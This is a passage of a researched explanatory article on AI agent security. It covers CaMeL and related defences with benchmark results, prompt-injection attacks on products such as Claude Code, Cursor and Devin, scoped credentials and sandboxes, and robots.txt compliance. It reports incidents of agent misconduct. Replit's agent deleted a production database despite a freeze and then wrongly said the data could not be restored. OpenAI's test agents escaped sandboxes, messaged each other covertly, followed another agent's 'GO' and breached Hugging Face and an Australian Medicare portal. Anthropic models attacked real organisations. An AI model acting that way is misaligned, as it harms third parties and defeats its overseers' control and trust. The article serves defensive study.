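| `address` | Bob's usual address | Attacker's address | Bob's email |
| `file` | The budget, which Bob may read | The same file | Company drive, Bob's email |
| `send_email` | Allowed, because the address is known | Refused, because the address is unknown and came from an email | |

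The instruction about invoices has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program has no line that forwards invoices. The false address does affect the program, which was written to send the file to whatever address the email contained. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the dual LLM pattern alone would not stop this attack. CaMeL's interpreter stops it by refusing to run the program's last line, though the deployer can have the interpreter ask the user for approval instead.

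The interpreter does all this without detecting the attack. If Bob had really changed his address, it would have stopped that email too, and a person would still have to find out whether the new address was Bob's.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists among the design's limits. If a user pastes a stranger's message into the request, the planning model reads it. The paper proposes screening requests first, though a screening model could also make mistakes.

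### False values of the right type

Typed interfaces provide part of the protection in this example. The second model has to return a value of the type the program asked for, here an email address, so the interpreter rejects a sentence about forwarding invoices.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends similar checks on every tool call, with a fixed format for the inputs and narrow permissions for each tool. In one example, an agent that looks after a fleet of vehicles can switch an overheating one to a lower-power mode, but only within a cap and only if someone can reverse the change. A fixed format also lets policies refer to specific inputs. The rule about recipients works because the email tool has a separate field for the recipient.

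But a type check can't catch a false value of the right type. Suppose the attacker leaves Bob's address alone and changes the requested file from the budget to the salary list. Both are valid file names, so the type check passes. The policy stops the email if Bob isn't allowed to read the salary list. If he is allowed, the file goes to Bob, which does little harm unless the attacker can also read Bob's mail.

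In the flight example, a field that accepts only a price keeps out the note about a seat deposit but would accept £95 for a flight that costs £195. If the program says to buy any flight under £150, the false price triggers the purchase. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which of its existing steps run.

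Free text is the weakest type because it can contain anything. If the program requests a summary of Bob's email, the summary can include the attacker's instructions. These instructions can't change the program already running, but they may mislead the person who reads the summary.

### Tasks solved and attacks stopped on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. It has 97 harmless tasks and 35 goals for an attacker, such as getting the agent to send someone a malicious link. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as saying that the design "effectively solves" the benchmark. In later tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but how much useful work it still got done varied widely from test to test.

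*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Its team, which includes someone who also worked on CaMeL, divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each running CaMeL, and attacked every model in 949 runs.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
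| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so the model's task figures cover only the other 45. With so few tasks, its loss of about seven points could be due to chance. But CaMeL clearly reduced the number of tasks solved much more for the three older models, which solved roughly half as many with it, than for the two newer ones. Newer models are probably better at writing a program that works the first time.

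GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the attack figures make a weaker case for the design than they seem to. On this benchmark, a deployer who added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would give up 13 points of useful work for no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed against GPT-5.5, and such attacks would justify using CaMeL with a strong model.

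These runs separated the two models but had no security policies switched on. The rule that refused the attacker's address would have further reduced the number of tasks completed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policies halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL solves. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks with policies on and no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49, and its policies blocked at least 17 of the harmless tasks. If the agent asked for approval instead, it would interrupt the user at least 17 times.

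Two competing projects got worse results when they tested CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it solved only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's security came from runs that stopped early. CaMeL was safe but didn't finish the user's task in 5,581 of the attacked runs, and in 4,706 of those it had made no more than two tool calls. The model in that test, MiniMax-M2.7, often failed to write a program that the interpreter could run. Rivals have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but a deployer who uses it with an unsuitable model could have the same trouble.

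Many of CaMeL's failures occur because it has to plan before reading anything. A user could reasonably ask a human assistant to "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", but CaMeL can't write the program for that in advance. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description, and a deployer would have to do the same once for each tool.

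CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task, using GPT-4o. A task that cost 10p would cost about 28p. Willison notes that using a smaller, cheaper model than the planner to read emails could save money. That model could run on the user's own computer, so that the company supplying the planner never sees the emails.

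### Several agents, screens and proofs

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents give each other tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

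The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which trusted that request as if it came from a user. The third agent's planner read the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately, and the receiving planner receives only the instructions. It stopped every attack in the benchmark. It lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by another seven points but did not lower Fable 5's.

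Garby and colleagues found a different gap, in how the interpreter tracks secrets. Suppose a program starts with a flag set to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that line never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. If the program sends an email only when the flag is "rich", the email reveals that the balance is not low. This leak is less of a worry than a forged address because the planner would have to write a program like this one.

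Their replacement is a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and computer-checked proofs show that the labels keep data apart as intended. An agent built in this language solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. For example, a company might require approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would check for that approval only when the program reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT searches every path through the program, and if one skips the approval, it sends that path back to the planner to fix. It can check 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies this way. Most of the rest depend on facts that are available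 only while the program runs, such as who can currently open a shared file.

Agents that operate a screen are the hardest case. A tool for sending email always sends email, but a click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. This makes it hard to write a rule that allows safe clicks and blocks harmful ones. The planner also has no access to the screen, so its program has to cover everything that might be there. The programs that Foerster and colleagues generated averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for AgentDojo.

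With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected agent kept 57% of the unprotected agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task, and 28% when it had one. It used 1.88 times as many tokens. A version based on FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many.

Branch steering remained a problem. Most of these programs include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The screen-reading model detected a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught only some of these advertisements. A second model could not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without also blocking a lot of ordinary work.

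A deployer that adopts CaMeL protects its own users even if no one else adopts it, but many deployers haven't separated trusted from untrusted text at all. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put the user's instructions and text from strangers into the same context.

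### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for applying the thinking behind CaMeL to agents in general. An operating system enforces limits on which files a program may open, without relying on the program to behave well. The paper proposes that agents restrict their models in the same way, so that a forbidden action fails whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or a goal of the model's own. Only a small trusted core, containing the policy and the code that enforces it, has to work correctly.

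The paper takes five principles from computer security. Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Tamper resistance means that the agent can't alter the trusted core. Complete mediation means that every request goes through the policy check. Secure information flow keeps data from reaching places where the policy forbids it, even through intermediate steps. The last principle, the human weak link, is that designers should expect people to approve things they don't understand and to make mistakes in the settings.

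The paper then applies these principles to eleven attacks on real products and finds a failure of secure information flow in all of them. The table lists the other principles the paper names for each attack, either in its summary or in its description of the case.

| Product or attack | What the attacker got the agent to do | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hide private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
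| ChatGPT's memory | Store an instruction that leaked all later conversations | Tamper resistance, least privilege |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Claude Code | Leak secret keys through a network command | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leak secrets after reading a planted support ticket | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
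| Devin, first attack | Publish its own files on the web | Least privilege |
| Devin, second attack | Send secret keys to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Amp | Change its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Run code in the user's browser that stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | Print hidden codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
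| "AI ClickFix" | Paste a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

In the Claude Code case, instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read the user's secret keys and put them into the address for a `ping` command, which tests whether another computer is reachable. The user's machine had to look up that address, and the lookup sent the keys to the attacker. Anthropic's software asked for permission before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running `ping`. A rule that tracked the keys could have stopped the command regardless of its name.

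Ten of the eleven attacks come from the published work of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and co-author of the paper, so they aren't a representative sample. The defences also weren't built and tested by rerunning the attacks. The paper makes a plausible case that the principles would have helped, though by its own account nobody yet knows how to apply them fully to several of the attacks.

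### Vague requests, spreading labels and missing layers

Somebody has to write the policy, and the paper describes this as an open problem. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent might book a flight and then sort out a tax return, so its permissions have to change with each request. Code can't enforce an instruction like "Don't share anything sensitive" until somebody defines "sensitive". A model could translate the instruction into precise rules, but then the trusted core would depend on a model's judgement again.

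The CaMeL paper acknowledges the same burden in a passage Willison quotes, which says that users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison adds that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself, even after two decades of working on application security.

Labels also tend to spread. Any part of what a model reads can affect its output, so the output has to be treated as depending on all of it. If an agent writes a summary of Bob's email, an airline's web page and the user's private calendar, the summary has to count as both untrusted and private. Anything based on the summary inherits both labels, and before long the agent can't send anything to anyone. CaMeL limits this by extracting single values, so an address taken from one email carries only that email's label, but this doesn't help when a task requires combining sources.

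Security engineers have long handled this with exceptions. A user might release one private fact, or trust one outside document for one purpose. Someone must authorise each exception, and the paper notes that doing so securely has long been difficult. Researchers are also trying to measure how much each input influenced a model's output, which might allow more precise labels.

The third difficulty is finding the right place to enforce a rule. In an ordinary computer, the operating system controls access to files and the browser controls which sites receive a login cookie, so each layer can enforce the rules it has the information to apply. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level actions, using a mix of web pages, apps and typed commands. In the `ping` attack, the operating system could detect a network lookup, but not that the address contained a secret key.

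### Whether a robust model would be enough

The paper also answers the objection that a sufficiently robust model would make such outside controls unnecessary. It accepts that defences in the model can stop many attacks, and that outside controls require engineering work and make the system slower and less useful. But it argues that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so permission shouldn't depend only on how a model interprets them. It adds that code gives the same answer every time, while a model may behave differently when it repeats a task or when an attacker slightly changes what it reads.

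The first reply is the weaker one, because a written policy can also misstate what the user wanted, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. But a wrong rule is at least easier to find and correct than a flaw in a model. People can read the rule before anything goes wrong. As long as the enforcement works, narrowing the rule also never permits something it used to forbid, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

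The second reply matters more for some agents than for others. If an agent drafts emails that its user reads before sending, a deployer might reasonably rely on training rather than pay nearly three times as much per task. Relying on training is harder to justify if the agent can send customer files to anyone without review, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

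## Limited credentials and sandboxes, and incidents where they failed

A deployer that can't tolerate even one successful attack can take away the access that would make the attack worthwhile. An agent that answers questions about a calendar doesn't need to send email, so the deployer can give it a credential that works only for the calendar. Deployers apply this principle, called least privilege, to agents mainly through scoped credentials, which limit what other services will do for the agent, and sandboxes, which are isolated computers that limit what the agent's code can reach.

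### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared commercial computer. Its compiler, which translated customers' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging notes, and one customer named the billing file. He had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

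Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is in the same position. The stranger who posted the note about a seat deposit can't charge the traveller's card, but the traveller's agent can, and it will do so if it obeys the note.

Hardy's remedy was to make whoever requests an action supply the authority for it. The compiler would then have written the debugging notes using the customer's own permissions, which didn't cover the billing file. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a separate credential for each task, covering only what the user asked for. A hotel review comes with no credential, so it can't expand the agent's access, but it can still lead the agent to misuse the access it already has.

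### What a scoped token allows

OAuth is the standard behind the screens on which one app asks for access to an account held with another. Suppose Dana wants an agent to check when she is free on Thursday. The agent's software sends her to the calendar company's own page, where she signs in and sees the access that the software wants. If she agrees, the calendar company issues a token, and the agent never sees her password. The software attaches the token to every request, and the calendar company's server checks it before answering. In simplified form, the token might grant this:

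```
holder:    scheduling agent
resource:  Dana's work calendar
actions:   read events
expires:   09:10 today
```

If the agent sends a request to delete a meeting, the server rejects it, whatever the model has read or decided. At 09:11, the server rejects every request made with this token, which was issued at 09:00. The table compares the token with a key to Dana's whole account.

| What a hijacked agent tries | Full-access key | Token to read one calendar for ten minutes |
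|---|---|---|
| Read Thursday's meetings | Works | Works until 09:10 |
| Read her email and files | Works | Refused |
| Email her contacts in her name | Works | Refused |
| Delete her calendar | Works | Refused |
| Reset her password at another site through her inbox | Works | Refused |
| Use a stolen copy of the credential next month | Works unless somebody has cancelled it | Refused |

The first row is still a risk. If Thursday's calendar includes an interview with a competitor, a hijacked agent that can also open web pages could leak that, and the token's expiry wouldn't undo the leak. A deployer therefore has to consider an agent's credentials together, because a harmless permission to read can become harmful when combined with a permission to send.

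The hijacked agent may also be able to get around the time limit. OAuth lets a service issue a second credential, called a refresh token, which software exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the agent can get the refresh token, it can keep renewing its access beyond the ten minutes. To prevent this, the deployer has to keep the refresh token in a separate program.

Limits this narrow also depend on the service that issues the token. Many services offer only broad permissions, such as reading all of a user's calendars. A 2023 extension to OAuth lets software request particular actions on particular resources, but the service has to support it. If it doesn't, a deployer can write a small program that holds the broad token and passes along only requests to read the work calendar. That program has more authority than the agent it serves, and a mistake in it could give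 the agent access to all the calendars.

### How much access agents have in practice

In 2025 the security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, which connect agents to tools and data. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived static keys, while only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key can still have narrow permissions, so these figures don't directly measure excess access, but they mean that a stolen key would often keep working.

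In a Teleport survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders, published in early 2026, 70% said their organisations gave AI systems more access than a person would get for the same work. Of the organisations with over-privileged AI, 76% reported a security incident, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. Teleport sells access controls, so it has an interest in that result. Companies that are careless with agents are probably also careless in other ways, so tighter permissions alone might not close the gap.

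Popular open-source agents show how excess access arises. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent like OpenClaw needs the user's account credentials, local files and third-party plugins to be useful. In the four agents they tested, the code that decided which files the agent could open ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over one could take over the other. Some of the agents' security rules were only sentences in a text file that the model read, and later text could override them. Since its release in November 2025, OpenClaw has accumulated over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques would fix many of the flaws, but that running the agents safely currently takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge that most people installing a personal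 assistant don't have.

Many products give the agent broad access and ask the user to approve each risky step. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. But users do seem to grow tired of the prompts. According to other Anthropic figures, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Watching works when an agent is editing code on the user's screen, but it is less useful when a single action can't be undone.

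Least privilege can mean more permission prompts. If Dana's agent finds a free slot and then needs to book it, it must get a new token, and she gets another prompt. A deployer can avoid some of these prompts by deciding in advance which actions are safe inside a boundary. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

### Replit's deleted database

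In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. No attacker was involved, but the agent still deleted the app's live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

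The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. He lost time and confidence in the product, but the outcome would have been much worse without a backup.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model, but the agent's credential still allowed it to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so agents could experiment on a copy. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. As the deployer, Replit could make these changes for all its customers at once, and the changes would have prevented the deletion even if the model had not improved.

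### The Hugging Face break-in

A sandbox is harder to secure when the agent inside it is trying to get out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It was also the deployer, running the models as agents on its own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model proposes. The agents were supposed to have no internet access.

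The agents reached the internet through a shared internal service that had internet access so they could install software. They found ways to make the service act for them, which made it a confused deputy. They also used it to leave one another messages, although they were supposed to be working separately. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and collected credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a user's account on another service. They gained administrator access to a research cluster inside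 OpenAI. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

One step depended on third parties' credentials. An agent found 14 Hugging Face keys exposed on the public internet, all with permission to make changes. Read-only or expired keys would have closed that route, though agents this persistent might have found another.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but had concluded from public documents that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

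OpenAI ran the tests without several safeguards that its products use: the usual system prompts (standing instructions to the model), the software that reviews an agent's actions, and the classifiers that screen for unsafe behaviour. There is a reason to remove some of these, since a test of the worst a model can do is less informative if the model holds back. But the sandbox then has to work without relying on the model to behave well.

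That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a test can be monitored without changing what the model can do. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it later ran the current version of its monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

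People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the messages, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, Axios reports. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing without understanding why the messages mattered, and the agents got out again within days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

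### The Medicare portal

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its older records for other victims and found several in Australia. During training and evaluation in June, it had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI, the model was supposed to use published statistics, but had difficulty finding them and took unauthorised actions (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

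The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the agency's access controls blocked it. It then turned to a statistics portal at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

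Once the agent could reach government websites, only each site's own security could keep it out. Services Australia hadn't built or deployed the agent, but its staff did much of the work of responding to the breach. They had to confirm the flaw, investigate overnight and secure the portal. Any skilled attacker might have used the same flaw, so the agency had reason to fix it anyway, but it had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's training.

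The agency couldn't start that work until it knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released to parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

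The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement that Gibson relays lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The difference is important to an agency deciding which passwords and keys to replace.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A reporting rule wouldn't have prevented the breach, but it could have cut some of the 29 days. It wouldn't have cut the time before OpenAI found the incident in its own records.

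### What OpenAI changed, and the escape in September

By late August OpenAI had paused some training and changed both the models and their environment. It isolated risky work more strictly, so that one compromised program wouldn't by itself open a path to the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, meaning access that a program keeps even when it doesn't need it. These restrictions apply the principle of least privilege to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

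OpenAI also began requiring reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. On the model side, OpenAI expanded training that rewards agents for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken or impossible, and for distrusting instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI has said it won't pass that cost on directly to customers.

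On 20 September another research model got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. Its task was to identify the author of some blog posts, and it used the connection to ask an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI considered this less serious than the earlier incidents. The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

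But the automatic stop didn't work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Staff were unsure whether to halt the run, and it took two and a half hours for somebody to shut it down by hand. 罗 (2026), a Beijing News reporter, adds in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that another monitor, built to detect this kind of network activity, had excluded the environment where the escape happened.

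On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for the second time in about three months. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved, even though the run's scoring already penalised such escapes.

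OpenAI has since moved frontier training into environments with no live internet connection. It can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September the people involved were still deciding whether to give one. The new system also stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make that decision as long as the monitor covers the right environment.

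### Whether any boundary can hold a capable agent

Some people conclude that a capable enough agent will find a gap in whatever confines it, so much of the protection has to come from the agent's own conduct. The Hugging Face records partly support this. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A stronger sandbox would have contained the probing but would not have stopped the model from attempting it.

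Agents in the same situation also behaved differently. Some read the messages, described the activity as unethical and declined to join in. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead when a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission even though the second agent had no authority to give it. The few refusals didn't protect Hugging Face, though the break-in wouldn't have happened if every agent had refused.

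OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the behaviour more than a hundredfold. If one run in ten would otherwise try to break out, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attempts over 5,000 runs from 500 to five. The sandbox would still have to stop all five, because agents that can share what they learn need only one success.

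*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the same incident doesn't show that containment can't work, because OpenAI had applied known security principles incompletely. OpenAI blocked the agents' direct connections, but a shared service could still connect for them, which broke the rule that every request must pass a check. The service also let supposedly separate agents pass information to each other and gave them more access than they needed to install software. The paper accepts that closing all such gaps is difficult, especially when containment depends on large general-purpose services.

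They are right that one badly divided system is weak evidence about a well-divided one. But the same reply could be made after any escape, since somebody can always find a missing principle afterwards. OpenAI's position in September is more informative. The company knew the principles, had just suffered a serious breach and was spending heavily on fixing the problem, and an agent still got out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new boundaries, and they found further weaknesses. That suggests the principles are still far from completely applied, though it is much better for OpenAI to find the gaps itself than for Hugging Face to find them.

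Better model behaviour also has limits, as a similar case at Anthropic shows. Clearwater (2026), a security company, summarises Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, but they believed they were still in a simulated exercise. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic found the three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, and that two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. The models' task was to attack the target, so a model willing to do that in a simulation would have had to recognise that the target was real in order to stop. A working network block would have protected the companies whatever the model believed.

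## Robots.txt and the sites that asked crawlers to stay out

Hugging Face had no control over the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from. Website owners can't limit what a stranger's agent is able to do, but since 1994 they have been able to publish a request in robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, so software can read the file and ignore it.

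In *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, Andrews traces the robots.txt file to Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer who proposed it on a web standards mailing list. Crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find, were beginning to index the web, and the file was originally meant to stop them overloading servers. Crawler operators followed the proposal for 28 years without a formal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published one in 2022 as RFC 9309.

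The comparison site in the flight example might publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help
```

In the first group, the site asks GPTBot, the crawler that gathers pages OpenAI may use for training, to stay away entirely. In the second, it asks every crawler the file doesn't name to skip search results, which the site has to compute afresh for each visitor. The help page stays open because when two rules match, the longer one applies.

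A crawler that follows RFC 9309 downloads a site's robots.txt before anything else and looks for a group with its own name. If it finds one, it ignores the general group, which can surprise site owners. For example, if the general group blocks search results and the site later adds a group for Microsoft's Bingbot with a single rule about images, Bingbot may crawl the search results again. If a site has no robots.txt, a crawler may go anywhere, but if the server fails when asked for the file, the crawler must stay out of the whole site. Crawlers may also use a saved copy for up to 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to work.

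A robots.txt file does not block requests. RFC 9309 states that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation, and the server will send a disallowed page to any program that requests it unless the site owner sets up a separate access control. Anyone can read the file, so a line that disallows `/secret/` also reveals that path.

### Why search engines obeyed

Search engines needed pages and site owners needed visitors. In *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for Cloudflare, Lee and Becker describe a 30-year deal in which crawlers copied pages and sent readers back. Ignoring robots.txt would have gained a search engine very little, since owners mostly excluded pages that made poor search results anyway, and it would have given owners a reason to block the crawler. Google still says that its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically.

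AI companies have less to offer in return, because an assistant that answers the question itself leaves the reader little reason to visit the source. TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licensing, tracks how often people click through from AI tools to publishers. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that this rate fell from 0.8% to 0.27% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. For publishers with AI licensing deals, it fell from 8.8% to 1.33% over the year. AI tools supplied about 0.12% of publishers' referrals, compared with roughly 80% from Google.

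Many owners responded by editing their files. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that OpenAI's crawler began appearing in them in August 2023, and that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for it by July 2025. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of top sites disallowed AI crawlers by name. Another 27.2% disallowed all bots, which covers AI crawlers whether or not the owner had them in mind. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in how open the web is.

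People with small sites are much less likely to have asked crawlers to stay out. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it did, though most didn't trust AI companies to comply. Robots.txt is free to publish, but some artists couldn't have used it because their hosting service gave them no way to edit the file.

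### What bots did when the rules got stricter

Liu and colleagues also put robots.txt files on their own sites to test which crawlers complied. Crawlers from most of the large AI companies did, but Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not.

Researchers at Duke University studied a wider range of bots in 2025 and got a more discouraging result. They collected 40 days of anonymised traffic records from 36 websites they controlled and studied 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site, they also tested three versions of robots.txt for about two weeks each.

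| Version of the file | What it asked of bots | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl delay | Wait a set time between requests | 0.618 |
| Limited access | Visit only one part of the site | 0.314 |
| Full ban | Visit nothing | 0.261 |

Compliance here is the share of a bot's requests that followed the rule. For the crawl delay, a request counts as compliant if it comes long enough after the bot's previous one. For limited access, a request must be for a permitted page. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant, because a crawler has to read the file to learn that it is banned. A score of 0.261 therefore means that about 26 in every 100 requests were for robots.txt and the other 74 for pages the owner had closed to crawlers.

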